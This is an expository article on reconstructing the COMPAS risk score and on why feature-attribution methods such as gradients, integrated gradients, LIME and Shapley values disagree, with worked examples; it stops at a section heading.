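| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.525 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.507 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.518 |

Including race reduced the error by only 2 or 3 percent, so Rudin and colleagues inferred that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. They added that COMPAS need not depend on race in any other way.

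The small change in error is weaker evidence than it looks. In the linear model, the drop in error from 0.573 to 0.562 means that race predicts a spread of √(0.573² − 0.562²) = 0.11 points that the other features miss. With two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 points between their averages. This figure is rough because the real sample has more than two groups, of unequal size, but decile 5 in the composite norm group is only 0.2 points wide. Knowing a person's race may therefore improve the prediction of their score only slightly, even if the average gap between groups is large enough to move people across the cut-off.

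All the models also make large errors of about half a point, more than twice the width of decile 5. They leave most of the score differences between people of the same age unexplained, so these results can't establish what accounts for those differences.

### Why other models give prior offences more credit

Prior offences rank much higher in an ordinary regression on nearly the same data. Rudin and colleagues reran ProPublica's regression on 5,759 observations and got a coefficient of 0.155 for each prior offence, with a standard error of 0.007. The ratio of coefficient to standard error is about 22, compared with 20 for being under 25 and 7 for being Black. Prior offences come first on that measure, as they did in ProPublica's original regression. Rudin and colleagues consider the significance levels invalid because of the way the regression handles age, but the association between priors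 and the score is clear.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. The regression is a surrogate model that predicts COMPAS scores from the public columns alone, so the weight it gives prior offences also reflects the missing questionnaire answers that they help predict. Suppose, with invented figures, that COMPAS ignored prior offences and added one point for a drug problem. If 20 percent of people with no priors and 60 percent of people with five priors have a drug problem, the two groups' average scores will be 0.2 and 0.6. A surrogate given only the number of priors would add 0.08 points for each one. An attribution method would then correctly report that priors are the surrogate's only important feature, even though COMPAS ignored them.

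Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of two other attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's columns, linear models by Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) and an additive model by Tan and colleagues (2018). They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, with a separate curve for each feature, but that the curves could still be wrong because of the missing answers.

Looking at the bottom edge avoids this problem for age, as long as the people on the edge have no points from unseen answers. But the problem returns when the researchers predict everyone's remainder, since most people do have such points. If people with longer records also have more problems with work and drugs, the missing answers should make prior offences look more important than they are. The missing answers therefore can't easily explain why Rudin and colleagues found such a weak link with prior offences.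 Errors in the criminal records are a better explanation, because random mistakes in a feature weaken its relationship with other variables.

### The authors' own caveats

Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that their criminal history data might be flawed, or that the sheriff's office might calculate the items differently. They rebuilt the histories from raw records because ProPublica had not published its processing code. The questionnaire items cover arrests, but the researchers counted charges because the arrest records lacked the legal codes needed to identify violent offences. They also had to guess some probation periods, because the court records often listed two starts in a row with no end between them.

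Rudin and colleagues also considered that the formula might take a form their models could not represent, but thought this unlikely because the models were so flexible. Another possibility was that the county had calculated some scores inconsistently, perhaps because answers were entered wrongly. COMPAS might also depend heavily on survey answers, including ones that reflect a person's economic position, such as how hard it is for them to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The researchers said they could not verify their hypotheses, since only the designers of COMPAS know the formula.

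### What this means for ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used three age bands. Rudin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, and corrected this in the 2020 article. Their objection still applies in a different form, since the bands put everyone between 25 and 45 in one group, while the reconstructed line falls by almost 0.9 points over that range.

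Grouping ages into bands could inflate the race coefficient, because the median Black defendant, aged 27, and the median White defendant, aged 33, fall in the same band even though the line is 0.34 points higher at 27 than at 33.

Rudin and colleagues called ProPublica's conclusions invalid, which goes further than their evidence. They reran the regression with the same three age bands. For a direct test, they would have had to replace the bands with their own age line and measure how far the race coefficient fell. Chouldechova's regression used age in years and still had a sizeable race coefficient, although it covered only people with no new charge. The bands probably account for part of ProPublica's race coefficient, but nobody in this exchange measured how much.

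Their other argument holds whatever the shape of the age effect. For every model that used race, they found one without race that was almost as accurate, so an accurate model with a race coefficient doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race or a stand-in for it. By the same reasoning, an accurate model without race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses neither.

### A rule that uses only age

Rudin and colleagues also used their age-only rule, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else, to question ProPublica's use of error rates. Besides the ten-point gap in false positive rates, the rule had a false negative rate about ten points higher for Caucasian defendants than for African-American ones. The pattern was the same when they split the data into ten random parts.

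The rule produces these gaps because African-American defendants in the data are younger on average, so more of them fall under the age limit, including more who are not arrested again. The article's abstract states that the rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, but the body acknowledges that COMPAS seems more unfair. In ProPublica's counts, the gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, about twice as large as the rule's.

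A rule that also uses prior offences comes closer. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very simple model based on age and priors had gaps as large as those of COMPAS. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives a short rule of this kind, which predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors.

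They also accused ProPublica of inconsistency. They argued that ProPublica's regression treated age and priors as acceptable reasons for a different score by holding them fixed, while its comparison of error rates held neither fixed. They suggested comparing error rates within each age group instead, but admitted that any policy aimed at young people would still affect African Americans more. Their argument is a good reason not to read the error rates as evidence about the formula. It is less persuasive against someone who objects to the unequal errors themselves, whatever causes them.

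### How many inputs COMPAS has

Critics have often described COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. After a January 2018 paper in *Science Advances* did so, the company equivant called the description "highly misleading" in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. Most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, such as treatment or housing, and are not used to predict risk. According to the company, the risk assessment has only six inputs.

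The numbers differ mainly because they are counts of different things. The questionnaire has 137 items. Up to 26 of them are used in the subscales of the violent score, and the printed equation for the final sum has five terms. Equivant did not name its six inputs, so the sixth remains unexplained.

The company was right on the main point. Rudin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that COMPAS "is based on 137 variables" and changed this to "up to 137" in the article. In their 2020 rejoinder, they agreed that the violent score uses at most 26. They still questioned why the company collects so much private information if simpler tools predict equally well. The larger number persists in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), which describes the tool as combining information from 137 questions to produce its risk classifications.

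### The company's commentary and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote a commentary on the 2020 article, which Rudin and colleagues quoted and answered in the same journal. Jackson and Mendoza said that the printed equation was "clearly informal" and that the guide was for practitioners, so it didn't cover variable transformations. Rudin and colleagues replied that an equation hardly looks informal, and that practitioners or reporters could easily misread it as Rudin's team had. They suggested that the real formula might apply a piecewise linear function to each age before weighting it.

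In the quoted part of their reply, Jackson and Mendoza do not defend a straight-line effect of age. If anything, they imply that the software transforms some inputs first, which supports the reconstruction but does not confirm its particular slopes.

They also objected to the check on whether any effect of age was left in the remainder. The models "without age" still used age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age and identical to it for people arrested for the first time. A model could therefore infer much of a person's age, so the nearly equal errors in the table don't show that the line removed the effect of age completely. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can use a feature to infer age even if the feature has no effect of its own.

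Their most useful objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. One arrest can lead to several charges, and one man in the article's examples had 22 prior arrests and 40 prior charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, the plot of the general remainder against the criminal involvement items showed a somewhat clearer bottom edge. They now thought that cleaner records might allow them to recover how the score depends on criminal history. The weak link they first found was therefore at least partly due to counting charges, and is poor evidence that COMPAS gives little weight to prior offences.

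### What only the company could settle

After the exchange, neither side defended the printed equation as the full calculation or claimed that all 137 items affect the risk scores. The general score's strong dependence on age stands, since none of the quoted objections challenges it. But the weights, the transformations and the way the four criminal involvement items combine are still secret, as is the contribution of the answers about school, work and drugs.

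More analysis of the public records is unlikely to supply these details, but someone with access to the software could find them by entering the same questionnaire twice, changing only the number of prior arrests, and comparing the two scores. Repeating this at different ages would also show whether an arrest counts equally at every age, as the reconstruction assumes. The company could run these tests at any time. Broward County could have run them too if, as Jackson and Mendoza wrote, every agency using the tools already has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes".

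Rudin and colleagues noted in 2020 that equivant was trying to make its model public under a patent. Equivant has since introduced a revised tool, COMPAS-R, and the company's *Risk Needs Assessments* describes the new tool's scoring as "point-additive" and transparent. According to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, customers had asked for clear, easily explained item weights. Publishing the new tool's weights would not reveal how the older software scored the Broward County defendants in 2013 and 2014.

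## Six explanation methods applied to one neural network

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues trained a surrogate neural network to predict COMPAS scores and explained its predictions with six widely used methods. The methods often ranked the features differently for the same prediction, even though a surrogate should be much easier to explain than COMPAS because researchers can run it on any input they choose, which outsiders can't do with COMPAS. The researchers called this the disagreement problem, and later papers used the name.

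The researchers had started by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

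### The network and its seven inputs

The researchers trained the network on 70 percent of their 4,937 defendants and kept the other 1,482 for testing. The features were age, sex, race, number of prior offences, degree of the charge, length of stay in jail and the re-arrest label. The network had four hidden layers, with 50, 100, 100 and 50 units, and predicted the risk group correctly for 84 percent of the test defendants. A logistic regression was equally accurate.

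The network's 84 percent accuracy is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the cut-off it used to divide defendants into high and low risk. A model that called everyone low risk would be right about 54 percent of the time if medium scores count as high, but about 80 percent of the time if only deciles 8 to 10 do. The second figure follows from error rates published by Flores and colleagues, which imply that about a fifth of defendants had a high score. The narrower definition seems more likely, because Rudin and colleagues found that the public columns leave much of the score unexplained. Under that definition, the network was only a few points more accurate than always guessing low risk.

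The re-arrest label is a strange input for this network, since it records what happened after the assessment. It still helps predict the score, because people with higher scores were re-arrested more often. Some factors that lead to re-arrest, such as a drug problem, may also affect the score without appearing in the other six columns.

Youth and a long record both predict re-arrest, so an attribution can give the label some of the credit that these features would otherwise receive. The six methods are still comparable because they all explained the same network.

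### What each method computes

Let f(x) be the network's output for a defendant x, and let xⱼ be the defendant's value for feature j.

The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ measures how fast the output rises as feature j increases, at the defendant's actual values and with the other features held fixed. For prior offences, it is roughly the effect of one more prior.

A network's slope can change abruptly between two very similar people. SmoothGrad reduces these changes by adding random noise to each of many copies of the defendant's features and averaging the gradients. Krishna and colleagues used 1,500 copies. The result is still a slope, in the same units as the gradient.

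Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, giving xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ. A defendant with no priors gets an attribution of zero for the priors count, however steep the slope is.

Integrated gradients requires a baseline x′, which is a reference person. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the defendant, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies it by the distance covered:

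attribution to feature j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates why averaging along the line matters with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is 0.034. The gradient and gradient times input both give the feature 0.034, while integrated gradients gives it 0.993. The methods would disagree in the same way about a defendant with twenty priors if a network's output stopped rising after the first ten.

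LIME creates random variations of the defendant's data and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations that are close to the real defendant. The model's coefficients are the attributions. Like the gradient, they describe a slope, but over a wider neighbourhood. They also depend on how the user draws the variations and defines closeness. Krishna and colleagues drew 3,000 variations per defendant.

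KernelSHAP computes Shapley values. It takes a subset of the features, keeps the defendant's values for those, and fills in the others from a background dataset. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes the next step, a weighted least-squares fit over many such subsets. The attributions add up to the difference between the defendant's prediction and the average prediction for the background data. (This is the interventional kind of Shapley value. The conditional kind fills in the missing features differently and can give other results.)

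With many features, KernelSHAP samples subsets of them, so two runs can differ by chance. Seven features have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and Krishna and colleagues used all of them. Their Shapley values were therefore exact for their background data, and sampling noise can't explain why KernelSHAP disagreed with other methods. For LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, they increased the number of samples or steps until the attributions hardly changed.

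### How the study measured agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' comments into six measures. Four of them use only the k features with the largest attributions in each explanation, regardless of sign. For most of the COMPAS comparisons, k was 5. The last column of the table shows the average result for two unrelated random rankings of seven features with random signs.

| Measure | What it calculates | Chance level |
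|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both explanations include | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include at the same rank | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both include with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k that both include at the same rank with the same sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
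| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.50 |

The chance levels differ so much because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues reported that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures, and interpreted lower values as more disagreement. Random rankings would also score higher on those two measures. A feature agreement of 0.7 on these data is therefore no evidence that two methods agree, while a rank agreement of 0.3 would be twice the level expected by chance.

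Rank agreement also fell as k increased. Random rankings would give 0.14 at every k, so the decline suggests that the methods agreed more often about the most important features than about less important ones. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who only wants to know the main reason for a prediction.

### Which methods disagreed

Six methods make 15 pairs. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features high when the other ranked them low.

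The disagreement had a clear pattern. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But the gradient and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with gradient times input and integrated gradients. This held for every measure and every value of k, and for the logistic regression as well as the network. (The researchers applied only LIME and KernelSHAP to the two tree-based models, which have no usable slopes.)

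Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement might grow with model complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate and different methods may fail in different ways. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the network than for the logistic regression. But complexity can't be the main cause of the split between the gradient methods, since the split also appears in the logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly and whose slopes are easy to compute exactly.

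The COMPAS results are a poor guide to which methods will disagree on other data. When the researchers explained an image classifier's predictions for photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly across all of its tasks and measures.

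### One linear score, three explanations

A model with two features is enough to reproduce the split. Suppose, with invented weights, that

score = 0.3 × priors − 0.05 × age

and that the average defendant has 3 priors and is 35 years old. A 38-year-old with 1 prior has a score of 0.3 − 1.9 = −1.6. A defendant with average values has a score of 0.9 − 1.75 = −0.85.

| Method | Priors | Age | Ranked first |
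|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | +0.3 | −0.05 | Priors |
| Gradient times input, or integrated gradients from zero | +0.3 | −1.9 | Age |
| Shapley value, or integrated gradients from the average | −0.6 | −0.15 | Priors |

The gradient measures how the score would change if a feature changed. One more prior would raise the score by 0.3, and one more year of age would lower it by 0.05.

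Gradient times input divides the whole score of −1.6 among the features. In effect, it compares the defendant with someone who has no priors and is zero years old. Age ranks first because the defendant's age, 38, is far from zero.

The last row shows why this person's score is 0.75 below the average defendant's. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the general rule that a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. For priors that is 0.3 × (1 − 3) = −0.6, and for age it is −0.05 × (38 − 35) = −0.15. Priors now have a negative sign, even though each prior raises the score, because this defendant has two fewer than average.

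All three explanations are correct and exact, but the agreement measures would show a serious conflict. The gradient and gradient times input rank the two features in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1. The gradient and the Shapley value rank them in the same order but give priors different signs.

The example also accounts for the pairs of methods that agreed in the study. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result as gradient times input. Krishna and colleagues list the number of samples for each method but not the baseline for integrated gradients. The close match between integrated gradients and gradient times input suggests that they used zero.

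### What changes when the units change

An analyst can record age in years, in decades or as a distance from the average without changing any prediction, as long as the weights and the constant change to match, but some of the attributions will still change. Each cell in this table gives the attribution to priors and then to age, for the same defendant. The last row assumes standard deviations of 5 priors and 12 years.

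| How the analyst records the features | Gradient | Gradient times input | Comparison with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, and age in years | +0.3, −0.05 | +0.3, −1.9 | −0.6, −0.15 |
| Priors, and age in decades | +0.3, −0.5 | +0.3, −1.9 | −0.6, −0.15 |
| Priors, and years since turning 18 | +0.3, −0.05 | +0.3, −1.0 | −0.6, −0.15 |
| Both standardised | +1.5, −0.6 | −0.6, −0.15 | −0.6, −0.15 |

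Recording age in decades instead of years makes its gradient ten times larger, so age becomes the top feature under the gradient method. Gradient times input does not change, because the value of age becomes ten times smaller. However, moving the zero point does change it. Counting age from 18 nearly halves the attribution to age, because the implied comparison is then with an 18-year-old instead of a newborn.

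Standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average defendant, so gradient times input gives the same attributions as a comparison with the average. In this example, the two explanations conflicted before this routine step in preparing the data.

Yes-or-no features such as charge degree have a similar problem. Suppose a felony adds 0.3 to the score compared with a misdemeanour. If the analyst codes felonies as 1 and misdemeanours as 0, gradient times input gives the charge 0.3 for a person with a felony and 0 for a person with a misdemeanour. Reversing the codes changes these values to 0 and −0.3. The gradient itself is also hard to interpret, because it describes a small step away from a felony charge, and no charge lies between a felony and a misdemeanour. This affects four of the study's seven inputs, since sex, race, charge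 degree and the re-arrest label are all categories.

Comparisons with the average stay the same when a feature's units change, but not when the feature is recorded in less detail. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites earlier experiments in which sorting ages into bins changed the importance that Shapley methods gave to features, even when the researchers changed only the form of the inputs and not the trained classifier. ProPublica made the same kind of change when it grouped ages into three bands.

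### How data scientists chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. They recruited 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and showed each of them five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. Each pair came from two methods applied to the same defendant, and each explanation had a bar for each of the seven features. The participants said how much the two explanations agreed and, unless the explanations agreed completely, which one they would rely on.

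The instructions mixed up the COMPAS score with reoffending. They described the network as predicting a COMPAS score "corresponding to" whether the defendant would commit another crime. Participants were also asked to assume that the high-risk prediction was correct. They could reasonably have thought about what makes people reoffend instead of what raises the network's output.

In 68 percent of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, even though the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Explanations for a typical defendant would have disagreed more.

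When the explanations differed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the times it was offered and gradient times input 7 percent of the time. In 38 percent of cases they chose neither and answered that it depends. These percentages come from small numbers, since 25 people answering five prompts each would have given only about 40 responses involving KernelSHAP.

Participants gave three main reasons for choosing one method over another. In 33 percent of cases, they thought one method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was newer. In 32 percent, one explanation fitted their intuition better. In 23 percent, they preferred LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Familiarity accounted for a quarter of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP.

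None of these reasons involves checking what the network does. Intuition is an especially poor guide for an audit, because people will choose the explanation that matches their expectations even when the model has an unexpected fault. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. In the linear example, the same method ranked age first only because ages are large numbers. The participant may have been right, but no one could tell from the explanation alone whether the weights reflected bias or an effect of the units.

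The study's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. It comes from a question about their everyday work and is based on only 14 people's answers. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods before, 19 of those answered the question, and 14 said they ran into disagreements. Seven of the 14 had personal rules of thumb and five had no way of deciding, which makes 12 of 14, or 86 percent. The other two measured how well each explanation matched the model. With so few people, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 98 percent.

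In the abstract of the 2022 version, Krishna and colleagues reported that practitioners did not seem to have a principled way to settle disagreements. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, they say more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

### A second network and the role of the baseline

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the comparison on COMPAS data with a new network. This network predicted the re-arrest label instead of the COMPAS score, so the label was no longer an input. They standardised the continuous features and gave each category its own column. The methods still disagreed about rankings, so the first study's unusual use of the label as an input did not cause the disagreement.

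They then took one feature at a time and checked whether two methods gave high and low attributions to the same defendants, instead of ranking the features for one defendant. By this measure, most methods apart from the plain gradients were highly correlated.

The linear score shows how both results can hold. For defendants with 1, 3 and 8 priors, gradient times input gives priors 0.3, 0.9 and 2.4, while comparison with the average gives −0.6, 0 and 1.5. The second set is always 0.9 lower, so the two correlate perfectly across defendants. But for any one defendant, subtracting 0.9 from priors and a different amount from age can change which feature ranks higher. The gradient is 0.3 for all three defendants, so it does not show how they differ.

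Koenen and Wright argued that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines rather than from some methods being worse than others. To test this, they trained hundreds of networks on simulated data with known feature effects and correlated the attributions with those effects. With standardised features and common ways of coding categories, most methods tracked the true effects well. Without standardising, gradient times input and other methods with a baseline of zero did worse, especially when effects were nonlinear. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed this problem for integrated gradients.

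The plain gradients did badly on this test, but in simulations where only half of 20 features mattered, they separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Methods that compare a person with the average can miss a feature that is important for that person. In the linear score, a defendant with exactly the average of 3 priors gets an attribution of zero for priors, although the gradient is still 0.3.

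This is good evidence that baselines can produce the kind of disagreement seen on COMPAS, but not that they produce all of it. The simulated features were independent and their effects were additive, whereas age, race and prior offences are correlated in the Broward County records. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two other sources, interactions between features and dependence among them, and shows that dependence alone can be enough to cause it.

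Koenen and Wright also go too far in saying that the correlations contradict the disagreement problem. A correlation across defendants ignores any constant difference between methods, but a defendant sees only one explanation. Whether a record of one prior counts as +0.3 or −0.6 matters a lot to that person, even if the two methods rank all the other defendants the same way.

### Whether the methods should agree at all

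Sarpong and Commey extend the argument about baselines. They describe every attribution method as the result of several choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, and which variations count as nearby. Methods that make different choices compute different quantities, and "it would be strange if they agreed". Their example is a plain gradient and KernelSHAP, two of the six methods in the COMPAS study.

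They propose four steps before anyone reports a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the ways they treat missing features.
3. Measure how much error comes from sampling or approximation.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods match on all of these.

The COMPAS comparison limits sampling error, because the Shapley values were exact and the researchers checked the other methods for convergence. All six methods also explained the same network with the same seven features. But most pairs of methods fail the second step because they don't share a baseline. The gradient has no baseline, gradient times input has an implied baseline of zero, and KernelSHAP uses a background dataset. By this standard, most of the reported disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities, and it doesn't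 show that any method is faulty.

That seems mathematically right, and the linear score supports it, but the practical problem remains. Participants in the user study had to choose between two bar charts with the same seven labels, and most of their reasons had nothing to do with which quantity they wanted. Sarpong and Commey accept that it is a failure to leave the baseline unstated, or to present a result that depends on a baseline as the only correct one. They propose a reporting checklist to prevent both.

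A comparison with the average is the natural way to explain to a defendant why the network rated them higher than other people. The gradient shows how the prediction would respond to a slightly longer record, though running the network again with one more prior is better. A comparison with a person aged zero is harder to justify, because it doesn't answer any obvious question about defendants.

### Attempts to make explanations agree

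Other researchers have tried to remove the disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training networks for both accuracy and agreement between explanation methods, so that the developer can control how much the methods disagree.

In *EXAGREE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) search among models that are almost as accurate as a given one and pick the one whose feature ranking best matches the ranking a user wants. They tested the approach on six datasets, including COMPAS, using the weights of a logistic regression in place of rankings from real users. The table shows the rank correlation between each COMPAS ranking and those weights.

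| Source of the ranking | Explaining the neural network | Explaining the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Shuffling each feature | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Separate decision tree | 0.95 | (not tested) |
| Model chosen by EXAGREE | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The model EXAGREE chose matched the target closely, but a random order of the features reached a rank correlation of 0.79. Random orders should average zero, and with seven features only about one in forty would score this high. The identical value in both columns suggests the researchers drew one lucky order and used it twice. With so few features, a high rank correlation on COMPAS is weak evidence unless the researchers repeat the random comparison many times. A simple decision tree also did as well as the model EXAGREE found by searching from the network.

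SHAP scores only 0.11 for the logistic regression, whose weights are known exactly. A Shapley value in a linear model is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so SHAP's ranking can differ from a ranking of the weights alone without being wrong. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of test in general because it compares every person's explanation with the same list of weights, although people differ in which features set them apart. The test also can't distinguish between very different models. With two features, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give the same agreement scores as weights of 0.99 and 0.98, because the order and signs are the same.

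Agreement between methods is informative when the methods could easily have differed. If prior offences ranked first under the gradient, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients from several baselines, their importance to that network would not depend on the choice of comparison. The match between gradient times input and integrated gradients is much weaker evidence. With a baseline of zero, the two are the same calculation for a linear model, so they would agree even if that baseline made no sense.

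Even if the explanations agreed completely, they would describe only the surrogate, not COMPAS. Choosing a surrogate because its explanation matches a preferred ranking is also risky. Rawal and colleagues warn that people can exploit disagreement between explanations to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as race. An agency that wanted race to rank last could use a search like EXAGREE's to look for an accurate surrogate whose explanation ranks it last. Li and colleagues prove that such a model doesn't always exist, but if the agency found one, its explanation would reflect the agency's preference and reveal nothing new about how COMPAS treats race.

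## Two Shapley values for a score that does not use race

COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet race had the largest average attribution in Mase and colleagues' analysis of its scores. Their method computes a conditional Shapley value, which can credit a feature for the information it carries about other features. An interventional Shapley value, which KernelSHAP computes, gives zero to any feature the model does not use. Researchers disagree about which version is right for a question like this one.

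### The formula and its four axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a team earns among its members. Applied to a model, the team members are the features and the earnings are the prediction. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in S are known. This function v is called the value function. If there are d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

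φⱼ = sum, over every set S that leaves out j, of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature j becomes known after the features in S. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly those features come before j when someone reveals all the features in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

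φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(none), which is the person's prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if they always change v by the same amount.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each attribution is the sum of the attributions under those two.

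Additivity is the least obvious of the four. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

None of the four axioms specifies what v should be. A model needs a value for every input, so an analyst who wants its prediction from race alone has to fill in the other features somehow. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways to do this that give very different attributions. Each set of attributions is the unique Shapley value for its own v, so the uniqueness proof is no basis for choosing between them.

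### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Suppose that a defendant's race is known and the number of prior offences is not. The interventional version fills in the missing number from all defendants, whatever their race. The conditional version fills it in only from defendants of the same race. If x is the defendant and X is a randomly drawn person, the two value functions are

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x's features in S, X's other features)

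conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people who match x on every feature in S

The two generally agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. ("Interventional" refers here to changing the numbers that go into a program. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for versions that also model how the features affect each other in the world.)

A chart labeled SHAP may show either version. Kumar and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version, but its KernelSHAP algorithm computes the interventional one. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, has an option for each. Even its conditional option assigns zero to a feature that the trees never use, because it gets its information about the data from the trees.

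### A score that uses only prior offences

An invented example shows the difference. A score equals 1 for people with many priors and 0 for everyone else. The population has two racial groups of equal size. In the first group 50 percent of people have many priors, and in the second 30 percent do, so the average score is 0.40.

Take a person from the first group with many priors. The score is 1, so the attributions must add up to 0.60.

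| What is known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Many priors | 1 | 1 |
| First group | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row, where race is known and priors are not. The interventional version still draws priors from the whole population and gets 0.40, while the conditional version draws them from the first group and gets 0.50.

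In the interventional version, priors get ½ (1 − 0.40) + ½ (1 − 0.40) = 0.60 and race gets zero. In the conditional version, priors get ½ (1 − 0.40) + ½ (1 − 0.50) = 0.55 and race gets ½ (0.50 − 0.40) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.05.

Both calculations satisfy the dummy axiom. The score does not use race, but the conditional value function depends on it, rising from 0.40 to 0.50 when race becomes known. Race gets 0.05 in the conditional version because the share of people with many priors differs between the groups in this population. If that share were 40 percent in each group, race would get zero in both versions.

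The conditional attributions for all four kinds of people are:

| Person | Score | Priors | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, many priors | 1 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| First group, few priors | 0 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Second group, many priors | 1 | +0.65 | −0.05 |
| Second group, few priors | 0 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Conditional Shapley values give two people with many priors and the same score different attributions for those priors, 0.55 and 0.65, because a long record is less common in the second person's racial group. Interventional Shapley values give priors +0.60 for anyone with many and −0.40 for anyone with few.

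The interventional figure is also an average over baselines. The person's record adds 1 to the score compared with someone who has few priors, and nothing compared with someone who has many. Since 60 percent of the population has few priors, the average is 0.60. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to name a single baseline person. Priors would then get either 1 or 0, and race would still get zero.

### An exact copy of the priors column

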